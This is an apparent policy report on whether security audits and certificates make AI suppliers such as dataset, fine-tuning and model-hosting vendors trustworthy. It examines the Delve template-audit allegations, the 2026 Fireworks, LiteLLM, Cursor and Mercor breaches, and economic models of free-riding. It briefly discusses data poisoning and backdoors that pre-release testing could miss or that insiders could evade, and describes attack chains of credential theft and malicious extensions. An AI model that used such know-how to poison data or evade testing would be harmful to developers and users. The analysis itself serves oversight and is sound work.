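In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, written specifically for companies that develop and fine-tune models. Under these guidelines, auditors should check that the company does adversarial testing, such as tests for poisoning, and deals with what it finds. They should also pick a sample of models and confirm that each was tested this way before release. However, the company runs the tests and the auditor reviews the records. The records would look fine even if the company used a weak test, or one that its own dishonest employee knew how to evade.

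Under the guidelines, an auditor checking that a company gets independent audits should obtain any existing SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 reports. The auditor should then confirm that these audits covered the training systems and data pipelines and took place at least once a year, and that the company fixed any problems they found. Using existing reports avoids repeating work. Checking their coverage would reveal whether a supplier had left its annotators' software out of the scope, but not whether the earlier auditor had ever looked at the evidence.

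SOC 2 similarly lets a supplier exclude a subcontractor's controls, such as its cloud host's, from the examination and refer customers to the subcontractor's own SOC 2 report. A developer might receive an assessment of its fine-tuning vendor that relies on the vendor's SOC 2 report, which relies on the cloud host's. Each of the three may cover a part that the others skipped, so they may not amount to three checks of the same controls. None of the three auditors needs to have tested the model.

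AICPA's October 2026 draft update to its SOC 2 criteria adds points of focus on data poisoning, training data management and model monitoring (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). AICPA will take comments until January 15, 2027, and if it approves the changes, they will apply to examinations that start on or after December 31, 2027. This should lead more auditors to ask about poisoning, but if points of focus remain optional, a supplier could still receive a clean report without testing for it. AICPA is also seeking comments on how suppliers should describe the systems that a report covers (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

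A newer certificate for AI agents, AIUC-1, does include tests of a system's behaviour. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that AICPA partnered with the company in October 2026 to offer an AI assurance certification. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) describes thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, with further tests at least every quarter. Quarterly tests are a big improvement on reading policies, but they would miss a backdoor unless one of the scenarios happened to contain its trigger.

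### The allegations against Delve

We have assumed so far that the auditor did the work. Delve, an American company founded in 2023, sells software that helps businesses prepare for SOC 2 and other audits. Delve told a reporter in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. One customer was LiteLLM, which makes software that connects applications to AI models.

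In March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver, who claimed to work for one of Delve's customers, accused Delve of faking compliance. The fullest account is DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*. The evidence came from a spreadsheet of customers' audit reports that Delve had accidentally left open to the public. Somebody emailed several hundred customers about the spreadsheet in December 2025, and DeepDelver and people at other customers then compared the reports.

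The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports. All but one included the same garbled sentence about the customer's infrastructure, and 492 shared another sentence with the same grammatical mistake. The consultancy Cyber Matters called 493 of the reports essentially the same document. Shared sentences alone don't prove that, but DeepDelver alleges that customers supplied only a signature, a short description of the company, a network diagram and an organisation chart, and that the rest came from a template.

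Some of this overlap could be innocent, since companies that buy the same software may well adopt the same policies and describe them in the same words. Overlap in the auditor's sections is harder to explain innocently, because the auditor is supposed to design the tests, carry them out and write the conclusions. DeepDelver says that the tests and conclusions were also identical, and that some reports contained finished conclusions before the customer had filled in its description.

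The 259 Type II reports are the most suspicious. Every one stated that the auditor could not test the control for security incidents because none had been reported, and every one left out the same word in that sentence. It is possible that no company had a reportable incident. If each had a 99 percent chance of avoiding one during the period, all 259 would do so about 7 percent of the time. But every report also stated that the company had lost no customers and had made no significant changes to key staff or their roles. Even if each company had a 90 percent chance of losing no customers during the period, the chance that none of the 259 lost any would be about one in 700 billion, assuming that the losses were independent.

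DeepDelver also says that Delve first quoted the writer's company $15,000 for SOC 2, then dropped the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems. Even if the whole $6,000 went to the penetration test, it would pay for only $30 an hour and leave nothing for the two audits. According to DeepDelver, the company only ever got an automated scan.

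Delve denied the accusations when they first circulated. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers that their audit reports were still valid and that the December email was "AI-generated" and contained "falsified claims". He said human error had exposed the spreadsheet, and he called the leaked documents drafts. Delve also published an article saying that no two of its audit reports were the same. According to the law blog Workplace Privacy Report, Delve disputed parts of the claims after the March article.

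Delve's best defence is that the documents were drafts, which an auditor might have corrected before signing. That doesn't explain why drafts would already contain test results. The source, DeepDelver, is anonymous and admits that its own company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies and kept quiet when customers received false answers based on them. The writer therefore has inside knowledge but also a reason to blame Delve.

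According to the account, some of the company's potential customers never opened its SOC 2 report. Others sent detailed questions and asked to see penetration test results that didn't exist, so the company lost several deals. If this is accurate, developers could expose a supplier's worthless report just by asking for the evidence behind it.

### What has happened since

The start-up investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, asked the company to leave its programme, according to Cyber Matters. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* reports that a class action in April 2026 accused Mercor, a dataset vendor, of lacking basic security protections. A court could decide that claim without considering whether an auditor had done honest work.

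AICPA has acted mainly through peer review, in which one accounting firm checks another's work. In May 2026 it warned reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewers who see signs of trouble, such as implausibly fast audits, may now compare about five files from different partners. If the files have identical reports, risk assessments and tests, the work doesn't meet professional standards, and the firm may have to bring in outsiders to review it. AICPA also planned to begin contacting the leaders of these reviews directly in June.

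Comparing an audit firm's files for different clients is a sensible way to detect template reports. If the firm reused one template for all its clients, two files would probably be enough to expose it. The comparison would be less effective against a firm that varied its wording but didn't run the tests.

Peer review is also slow to reach new firms. Pearlman explains in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* that a firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. Until then it can truthfully advertise that it is enrolled, although nobody has reviewed its work. Its owners could then close it and open another. Pearlman also describes a notice in which AICPA promised to act against any members found to have broken professional standards in the case of an unnamed compliance vendor. AICPA can expel a member, but only a state accountancy board can take away an accountant's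 licence.

Some in the industry think these bodies have been far too lenient. Probo's *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026) claims that audit firms kept their licences despite repeated complaints that their reports were meaningless. Probo sells compliance services, so it gains if customers distrust its rivals, and its letter came out before AICPA's new guidance. But accountants had complained about such reports before the Delve allegations became public. In the February article in the Journal of Accountancy, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman described cheap reports that were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". By then, dozens of software vendors were selling fast SOC 2 preparation, and some referred their customers to small accounting firms that had agreed to work with them. Schellman competes with those firms, but the complaint still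 suggests that the problem goes beyond one company.

### What happens when the audited firm doesn't choose the auditor

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Certain polluting factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. As with SOC 2, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but independent teams measuring the same kind of emissions found that 59 percent did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

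The trial covered 473 factories over two years. About half carried on as before. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams later repeated a sample of the measurements at some factories. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked in both groups at once were more truthful in the one with the new rules, so the improvement didn't simply come from hiring more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to act on accurate reports. The worst polluters made the largest cuts.

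These changes had large effects, and a certifier of AI suppliers could copy them, but the researchers introduced them together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment stops a supplier from shopping for a lenient auditor, and central payment removes the auditor's fear of losing a client. Repeating some of the tests makes it risky for an auditor to invent a result. AICPA's peer reviews provide some of the same deterrent, but the accounting firm normally chooses and pays its reviewer, which creates a similar conflict of interest.

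An auditor in Gujarat needed only a working instrument and the willingness to report its readings honestly. Much of a SOC 2 examination is similar, since a second auditor can check the same access records to see whether former employees still have accounts. The Gujarat reforms would help against auditors who hide what they find, but they wouldn't help an honest auditor recognise poisoned data.

### Can a certificate be worse than nothing?

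A weak certificate can attract the companies that most need to look trustworthy. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, Edelman (2011) tested this for privacy seals that websites paid to display. He compared lists of certified sites with data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites, signed up for their emails and tried their downloads to see which ones sent spam or installed unwanted programs.

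Among sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the leading provider, 5.4 percent were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5 percent of other sites. Customers who relied on the seal were therefore choosing from a group with more than twice the rate of untrustworthy sites. This doesn't mean that the seal made sites worse, since honest, well-known sites had less need of one and TRUSTe's requirements were easy enough for dishonest sites to meet. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised, and the company settled.

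Sites certified by a stricter rival, BBBOnline, were slightly more trustworthy than average, so a paid seal can be somewhat informative if it is hard enough to get. An AI developer shouldn't assume that suppliers with SOC 2 reports are worse than others, especially as large customers now demand a report from nearly every supplier, careful or not. But because of that demand, a developer can learn little about a supplier from the fact that it has a report, unless the audit is hard for a careless company to pass.

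### The best case for certification

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014, has some of the most encouraging figures. To get the certificate, an organisation must use firewalls, configure its devices securely, install updates promptly, limit what each user can do, and protect against malware. An assessor reviews the organisation's answers to a questionnaire and, for the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, also tests its systems. The government reports that organisations with these controls make 92 percent fewer claims on cyber insurance.

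As with CTPAT, selection probably explains some of this, since careful organisations are more likely to volunteer. Small firms are also likely to make fewer claims than large ones, so a fair comparison would match certified and uncertified firms by size and industry. But selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference. If the firms that chose certification would have made half as many claims as other firms without it, the controls would still have to prevent 84 percent of those claims. If they would have made only a tenth as many, the controls would have to prevent 20 percent.

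There is also direct evidence that the controls work. Researchers at Lancaster University examined how 200 known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet would affect the networks of four small firms. The Cyber Essentials controls fully or partly protected the networks against nearly all of them. Selection can't explain this result, because the researchers compared the same networks with and without the controls. However, they assumed that the firms had applied the controls properly, which a certifier has to check.

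*Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) separates the two effects more directly. It covers American workplaces certified under OHSAS 18001, a safety management standard audited much like ISO 27001. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than others. After certification, their injuries and illnesses fell by about another 20 percent relative to similar workplaces. So auditing procedures can improve outcomes, even when the company chooses and pays the auditor.

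This is encouraging for the parts of AI suppliers' security that are like ordinary computer security, such as keeping intruders out of a vendor's systems. But both results depend on harm that somebody notices and records. An injured worker usually knows about the injury, and a hacked company has a reason to claim on its insurance. A developer that trains on a poisoned dataset may never find out, so a low number of claims against certified dataset vendors would be little evidence of whether their data were clean.

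## What do breaches of certified AI suppliers show?

Two AI suppliers that advertised security certificates had serious breaches in 2026: Fireworks AI, which fine-tunes and runs models, and LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to models. A careful auditor might have caught LiteLLM's failure to revoke a leaked key, but most of the other failures involved things that auditors check lightly or not at all.

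### Two intrusions at Fireworks

Fireworks, which has more than 10,000 customers, sells fine-tuning and stores model weights. It has a SOC 2 Type II report and is certified to ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and ISO 27701, a standard for managing personal data. Fireworks AI's *Fireworks Achieves Triple ISO Certification* lists customers' datasets and fine-tuned models among the things the company protects with access controls, audit trails and monitoring. The company also promises customers simpler security reviews and faster purchasing. The certificates would therefore lead customers to check Fireworks less.

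On October 6, 2026, Fireworks found that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the intruder had reached the settings of jobs that customers ran to evaluate models. These settings included keys and tokens, the secret codes that let one program use another. In its first bulletin, on October 9, Fireworks said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic.

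A month later, after an investigation with the security firm Palo Alto Networks, Fireworks reported that the same intrusion had exposed "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. The first bulletin may well have been accurate, since it described only what Fireworks had found in three days, but a customer who took it to mean its data were safe could have been wrong for a month. Fireworks advertised audit trails, but they evidently did not quickly show what the intruder had taken.

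By then, Fireworks had suffered a second intrusion. On October 23, a cloud provider that hosted its research machines had a security incident. The next day, an intruder reached those machines through the provider and ran an unauthorised program on them, which exposed more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks detected this intrusion the day it happened and has seen no successful attack on its customer-facing systems since October 25.

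Fireworks blames criminals who steal access to AI models and resell it, a practice called LLMjacking. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) notes that this is the company's own attribution. LLMjackers make money by running models at somebody else's expense. Google investigators have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. If Fireworks is right, the thieves mainly wanted keys, and the theft of datasets and unfinished weights may have been incidental.

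It would also mean that the attackers were criminals rather than a state, so a certificate specifying RAND's SL3 would have covered them. Fireworks has not said how the attackers got its credentials. It has found no sign that they took prompts or answers from its inference service.

### How the damage reached Uber, Notion and Cursor

Three customers have traced their own incidents to Fireworks, though David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three.

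Uber kept images of drivers' licences in a cloud environment that Fireworks could access. On October 7, an intruder used compromised credentials to read the images, along with names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers extracted from them. Fireworks told Uber two days later, and Uber cut the connection immediately. Early filings in three states listed 7,870 people, but the total was 149,346, according to *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026).

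Uber had set up alerts for this environment, but none fired. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) gives Uber's explanation, as quoted in a former driver's lawsuit against Fireworks, that Fireworks had validated the credentials and permitted that kind of data flow. Uber's monitoring did not distinguish the thief's activity from its supplier's normal work.

Fireworks discovered the misuse on October 6, but the intruder could still use credentials to read Uber's data on October 7. If Fireworks had revoked every potentially affected credential on October 6, it might have prevented this theft, although it would probably also have interrupted service for many customers. The lawsuit alleges that Fireworks lacked reasonable safeguards, but only "on information and belief", without evidence from inside the company.

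Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, heard from Fireworks on November 2 that intruders had accessed a small set of Notion's data. Notion found only synthetic test data in the set, but disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted everything it held at Fireworks the day after that. On November 6, Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might have reached customer data too. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), the final set of accessed data included transcripts of chats with Notion's AI from fewer than 1 percent of workspaces. Most transcripts had no label connecting them to a user or workspace. Notion's quick deletion did not remove the copies the intruders had taken.

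The worst effects were at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of traces, which are records of what its coding agent had done, mostly in 2025. The key let its holder read the traces but not change them, a restriction an auditor would probably have approved. But some traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove, and the attacker used these to enter Cursor's own systems (CyberSec24, *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users*, 2026).

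On October 29, the attacker replaced copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace with malicious ones designed to give the attacker lasting remote access to users' computers. They stayed up for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users received them. On most machines, the remote login would have failed because the malicious code had errors and the extension lacked administrator rights. Cursor's *Security notice*, published that day, did not mention Fireworks. Cursor explained the connection about two weeks later. It has since moved all its inference traffic away from Fireworks, according to *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026).

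In Cursor's case, a confidentiality failure led to an integrity failure. Somebody copied a dataset, found credentials in it, and used them to tamper with software that thousands of developers trusted. The theft of training data can therefore harm an AI developer beyond the loss of the data itself.

### From a security scanner to a dataset vendor

LiteLLM had obtained SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification with the help of Delve, the company accused of faking compliance. In March 2026, criminals calling themselves TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for known weaknesses. LiteLLM's automated build system installed the compromised version, which let the attackers insert malicious code into two LiteLLM releases published on PyPI, the public site from which programmers download Python software.

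The two releases were available for only 40 minutes, but automated systems download LiteLLM constantly. Their code collected passwords, cloud keys and access tokens. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) takes its figure from an estimate by the security firm CloudSEK, which reconstructed who was exposed but did not confirm a theft at each organisation.

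One of the victims was Mercor, a dataset vendor worth $10 billion that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Another criminal group, Lapsus$, said it had taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and database records, and published samples. Unconfirmed reports said the thieves might have obtained customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. Meta paused its work with Mercor.

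The attack passed through two suppliers before it reached Mercor, the dataset vendor, and Meta may never have thought of either as its supplier. A certificate for Mercor would have protected Meta only if the auditor had looked at how Mercor handled outside software.

LiteLLM was compromised again in October, through the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company had accidentally published a file containing the key in May, and staff removed the file but did not revoke the key. The attacker used the key to get a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories, then released another malicious version. It was available for about two hours and had about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud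 logins to see which AI models they could reach.

After the March attack, LiteLLM said it would leave Delve and have its certification redone. It is unclear whether LiteLLM had new certificates by October, so the second breach is not evidence against a new auditor.

### Would an honest audit have prevented these breaches?

| Breach | What failed | Would an honest audit have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
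| LiteLLM, March | A build system that installed a compromised tool; the certificates were also doubtful | Probably not |
| Mercor, March | Software from a supplier; Mercor's certificates are unclear | Probably not |
| Fireworks, October 6 | Control of internal credentials, which ISO 27001 covers | Possibly |
| Fireworks, October 24 | A cloud host's security, perhaps outside the certificates' scope | Probably not |
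| Cursor, October 29 | A stolen Fireworks key, then credentials left in Cursor's own data | Not an audit of Fireworks alone |
| LiteLLM, October | A leaked key that staff did not revoke | Quite possibly |

LiteLLM's certificates were doubtful, but an honest audit might not have prevented the March attack. The attack came through Trivy, the tool LiteLLM used to scan its software for weaknesses, and an honest auditor would probably have counted that scanning in LiteLLM's favour. LiteLLM could have protected itself by fixing the version of each build tool and approving every update, because its system would then not have fetched the bad version automatically. However, SOC 2 leaves the choice of controls largely to the supplier, and many honest auditors would have accepted a build system without this control.

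The first Fireworks intrusion does more damage to the case for certificates. There is no public sign that its auditors were careless, and access control is a central part of ISO 27001. The controls may have worked for every account the auditors sampled but failed for the one the attacker used. An auditor could have helped by noticing that some credentials gave more access than they needed to. Fireworks later removed excess privileges and restricted access between its systems, which suggests that such credentials existed, although most companies tighten security across the board after a breach.

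For the second intrusion, the scope of the certificates determined what the auditors had to examine. If the certificates covered only the systems that serve customers, the auditors had no reason to examine research machines at an outside host. If they covered the host, the auditors may have relied on the host's own certificate. A better audit would have traced the customers' data to every machine that held a copy, and the auditor could then have asked why research machines held any.

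LiteLLM's leaked key was the failure that an honest audit had the best chance of catching. LiteLLM's staff knew the key had been exposed, and revoking an exposed key is basic practice. An auditor who asked for a list of recent incidents and proof that the company had dealt with each one could have found the mistake without knowing anything about AI. A small company has few enough incidents for an auditor to check them all.

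The audit would also have had to take place during the roughly five months before the attack when the key was usable. An auditor who came once a year, on a date unrelated to the mistake, would have had about a 40 percent chance of visiting in that period. With visits every four years, as in CTPAT, the chance would have been about 10 percent. An automatic check that tried every exposed key each day would have found this one almost immediately.

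### The payment-card defence

The payment-card industry has dealt with breaches of certified companies for much longer. Businesses that handle card payments must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, and the larger ones have an approved assessor check them every year. The business usually chooses and pays the assessor, as with SOC 2.

An assessor judged Heartland Payment Systems, an American card processor, compliant in April 2008. In January 2009, Heartland announced that intruders had been collecting card numbers from its network, about 130 million of them by later estimates. Visa removed the company from its list of compliant processors that March and restored it within months. Visa's chief risk officer, Ellen Richey, said that investigators had never found a breached company to be compliant at the time of its breach. But Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, said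 that the company's audits had been worthless.

The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013. About two months later, attackers put malware on its tills and stole about 40 million card numbers. They got in with credentials stolen from a heating and refrigeration contractor, much as Uber's attacker used credentials from Fireworks. Target's security software, unlike Uber's, raised alerts, but staff did not act on them.

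Richey's claim could be true, because companies let their security slip between assessments and attackers look for lapses. Verizon, which assesses companies and investigates breaches, reported in 2015 that fewer than 30 percent of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. It also said that none of the breached companies it had investigated over ten years was fully compliant when it was breached.

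These figures could be evidence that the standard works. If 29 percent of companies are compliant at any moment and compliance makes no difference to the risk of a breach, the chance that ten breached companies would all turn out to be non-compliant is only about 3 percent. But this calculation assumes that investigators judge breached companies as strictly as assessors judge the rest. An investigator knows how the attacker got in and can work backwards to a requirement that the company failed to meet. Because the standard has more than 200 detailed requirements, some open to interpretation, the investigator will nearly always find one.

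If a breach is treated as proof that the company had stopped complying, no breach can count against the standard or the assessor. The claim that compliant companies don't get breached becomes true by definition, so nobody can test it. A certifier of AI suppliers could use the same defence for Fireworks, by arguing that a company following ISO 27001 properly would not have lost control of its credentials.

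The defence also doesn't help customers choose a supplier. When Uber chose one, it could see whether the supplier had a certificate, but not whether it would still comply with the standard on October 7. To be useful, a certificate has to predict what happens after the audit. A fair test would therefore count every breach of a company that held a certificate at the time, whatever investigators concluded later. If certified companies often stop complying within months, that is a weakness of the certificate.

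### Why these cases give no breach rate

A few breaches at certified suppliers can't show that certificates are useless, because nobody has counted the certified suppliers that weren't breached or the uncertified ones that were. When nearly every supplier has a certificate, most breached suppliers will have one too, even if certificates work well.

Suppose there are 1,000 suppliers, of which 950 are certified, and certification halves the yearly chance of a breach from 4 percent to 2 percent. On average, 19 certified suppliers and 2 uncertified ones would have a breach each year. About nine in ten of the news stories would be about certified suppliers, although certification would have prevented 19 other breaches.

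News stories are also an unreliable way to count breaches. The Fireworks breach became widely known partly because thieves took driving licence numbers, and US states require companies to notify people when that happens. These laws generally cover personal information, not model weights, so a supplier that lost only a customer's weights might tell only that customer.

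## Who gains from certification, and who can free-ride?

Customs authorities already inspect cargo, so they can reward trusted traders at little expense by inspecting them less. AI suppliers face no routine inspection that a certifier could waive, and the substitute rewards that existed in 2026 were patchy, especially for dataset vendors. Weak rewards are a problem because suppliers pay for their own security, while much of the benefit goes to their customers, their partners and other certified firms.

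### What could replace faster border crossings?

CTPAT also attracts companies because non-members, as Lieggi and colleagues point out, face more inspections and unpredictable delays. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe a similar reward in Mexico's Clean Industry Program, which in effect lets certified firms delay inspections and possible fines. Both schemes work by lifting a burden that the government had already imposed.

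AML RightSource's *Leveraging CTPAT's Anti-Trade-Based Money Laundering Potential* reports a concern that some firms don't apply to CTPAT because they think membership costs more than it's worth. CBP has responded by looking for ways to cut the cost and stressing benefits that are hard to price, such as reputation.

For an AI supplier, the closest equivalent to a border inspection is the customer's own checking, and customers could safely drop some of it. If 30 customers each send a vendor a security questionnaire that takes 20 hours to answer, one certificate could save the vendor up to 600 hours. But customers shouldn't stop testing the data or the model, because lighter testing is the benefit an attacker would want most. AML RightSource warns that criminals could get CTPAT status for firms that seem law-abiding and then use it to move illicit goods. A dishonest dataset vendor could similarly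 get certified and then use that status to sell harmful data.

Buyers' preference for certified suppliers is the best-developed substitute. Many large customers already insist on a SOC 2 report, and the British government has required Cyber Essentials for some of its contracts since 2014. In the United States, the security framework that Congress ordered for the Pentagon's AI suppliers covers model weights, training data and source code, according to OSIbeyond's *CMMC Is Getting an AI Upgrade*, so it could affect dataset vendors, fine-tuning vendors and custodians. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, also issued AI contract terms around the start of October 2026 that buyers could use at once, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A government could use terms like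 these to favour certified suppliers, but if it required every supplier to be certified, the scheme would no longer be voluntary.

Some protection from liability exists, but it doesn't fit the main risks. Since 2018, an Ohio law has given businesses a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security follows a recognised framework, such as the ISO 27000 family. Because the law concerns personal information, it wouldn't protect a vendor that delivered poisoned data, or a host that lost a customer's weights but no personal records.

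Certification already brings cheaper insurance on a small scale. British organisations with a turnover under £20 million can get £25,000 of cyber insurance with their Cyber Essentials certificate. Insurers would find data poisoning much harder to price than ordinary hacking, since they have few claims to learn from.

Easier export approval, as in the Validated End User programme for data centres, comes closest to the customs model, because the US government lifts a burden that it imposes. It may appeal to custodians that need advanced chips abroad, but it does not help a company that sells annotated text.

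### Four kinds of free-riding

Some members can take the benefits before anyone has checked them, as most CTPAT members could in 2004. This would be worse in AI, because a dataset vendor on CTPAT's timetable could finish a whole contract in the year before its first visit. Customs officers can start opening a trader's containers again after a bad visit, but a developer can't easily remove a vendor's data from a model it has already trained.

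Some members of a certification scheme pass the checks but spend as little as they can, because they share the label's reputation with everyone else who has it. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that when self-regulation fails, it often harms the whole industry. Suppose 100 certified vendors share a label, and a scandal at one of them would lose the group $50 million in business, spread evenly. The vendor at fault would lose only $500,000, so it might not spend $1 million to prevent the scandal, even though the group would want it to. Firms outside a scheme can benefit too. Nash observes that companies enjoy many of the collective benefits of trade associations without joining.

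A firm can also rely on its partners' security. Suppose that one batch in 50 from a careless vendor is poisoned, that each poisoned batch costs the developer $1 million, and that screening would catch half of them. Screening is then worth $10,000 a batch. If the vendor improves and only one batch in 500 is poisoned, screening is worth $1,000, and a developer paying $3,000 a batch for it has good reason to stop. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) describes the same effect with vaccines, since a person gains little from a vaccine if everyone else has had it. Stopping is reasonable if the developer is right about the vendor, but if it has trusted a certificate that is weak evidence of security, neither of them will catch the poisoned data.

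Finally, buyers can rely on audits that others paid for. If a thorough inspection costs $200,000 and is worth $50,000 to each of a supplier's ten customers, it's worth $500,000 in total, but no customer would pay for it alone, and each would rather wait for another to do it. In practice the supplier usually pays, even though this creates a conflict of interest. A certifier could instead charge each of the ten customers $20,000, as long as it withheld the results from those who refused to pay.

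### When a partner's neglect makes security less worthwhile

Kunreuther and Heal mostly studied a different problem, in which one firm's carelessness gives its partner less reason to be careful. Their main example is airline baggage. An airline can screen all the bags it checks in and still load a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 was in a bag that travelled from Malta through Frankfurt to London, and nobody inspected the bag at either transfer airport.

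The same thing can happen to two AI firms with access to each other's systems, such as a fine-tuning vendor and the host of its models. Each firm decides whether to spend *c* on security. If it doesn't, it has a probability *p* of a breach through its own systems. In the model, spending *c* removes this risk entirely. If its partner doesn't invest, the firm also has a probability *q* of a breach through the partner, which its own security can't stop. A breach costs *L*, and a second breach adds nothing to the loss.

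When the partner is secure, the firm expects to pay *c* if it invests and *pL* if it doesn't, so it should invest if *c* is less than *pL*.

When the partner is insecure, investing costs *c + qL*, because a breach can still come through the partner. Not investing costs *pL + (1 − p)qL*. The firm's own systems cause the loss with probability *p*, and the partner causes it in a fraction *q* of the remaining cases. Investing is cheaper if

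*c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL*,

which simplifies to *c < p(1 − q)L*. The firm is willing to spend less than before because, with probability *q*, the partner would have caused the loss anyway.

Suppose *L* is 1,000, *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.25. The firm will spend up to 200 on security if its partner is secure, but only up to 150 if the partner isn't. The table gives the firm's expected cost when security costs 170.

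| | Partner invests | Partner doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|
| Firm invests | 170 | 420 |
| Firm doesn't invest | 200 | 400 |

If the partner invests, the firm saves 30 by investing too. If the partner doesn't, investing leaves the firm 20 worse off. The two firms can therefore settle into both investing or both neglecting security, and neither gains by changing alone, even though each pays 400 when both neglect security and only 170 when both invest.

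Even an imperfect certificate could help here by giving each firm evidence that the other has invested. If a certified partner is really secure with probability *s*, the firm gains 200*s* + 150(1 − *s*) by investing. This is more than the 170 that security costs if *s* is above 0.4. If security cost 190, *s* would have to be above 0.8. If it cost more than 200, the firm wouldn't invest even with a perfectly reliable certificate, although both firms would be better off if they both invested, as long as the cost was below 400.

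In the model, the reward a firm needs depends on the cost of investing. At a cost of 170, a reward of just over 20 would make investing worthwhile whatever the partner did. At a cost of 300, the firm would need a reward of more than 100 even if its partner were secure. Modest rewards might therefore be enough for ordinary precautions, such as revoking old keys, but probably not for the defences that RAND recommends against state attackers.

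Cheaper insurance wouldn't fully solve the problem. If a firm's partner is insecure, the firm's investment saves its insurer only 150 in expected claims, so the insurer can't afford a discount of 170. A single insurer covering both firms could offer each a discount of 200, on condition that both invested.

Liability would be a stronger incentive. If a firm had to pay for breaches it passed on, investing could be worth up to 450 to it. Kunreuther and Heal warn that tracing a loss to its source can be slow and expensive, as it was after Pan Am 103, when experts needed many months. Protection from liability is still a risky reward for certified suppliers, because if the certificate is easy to get, careless firms would escape the costs that might have made them careful.

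With more firms, how a breach spreads matters a lot. A bomb can destroy only one plane, but a virus can infect every computer on a network. Kunreuther and Heal's own example keeps *L* at 1,000 and *p* at 0.2 but sets *q* at 0.1. Their formulas give the most that a firm would spend if none of the others had invested.

| Number of firms | If a breach can spread to only one other firm | If a breach can spread to every other firm |
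|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 180 |
| 10 | 181 | 77 |
| 50 | 181 | 1 |

AI suppliers are closer to the right-hand column, because an attacker can use stolen keys or malicious software against many firms at once, as in the LiteLLM attacks. In such a network, certifying only a few suppliers would do little to encourage the rest.

Large buyers might be able to change this. Heal and Kunreuther's later general model, also called *Interdependent Security*, identifies the smallest group of firms that can tip all the others into investing. The leading AI developers could be such a group if they refused data from uncertified vendors, much as Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines could refuse bags from airlines that don't screen them. Developers would have to be careful about agreeing to do this, since antitrust law often restricts the penalties that competitors can impose jointly.

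The model treats *p* and *q* as fixed, but in practice attackers can move from well-defended firms to weaker ones. That would give the remaining careless firms more reason to invest than the model predicts.

### What happened in the chemical industry

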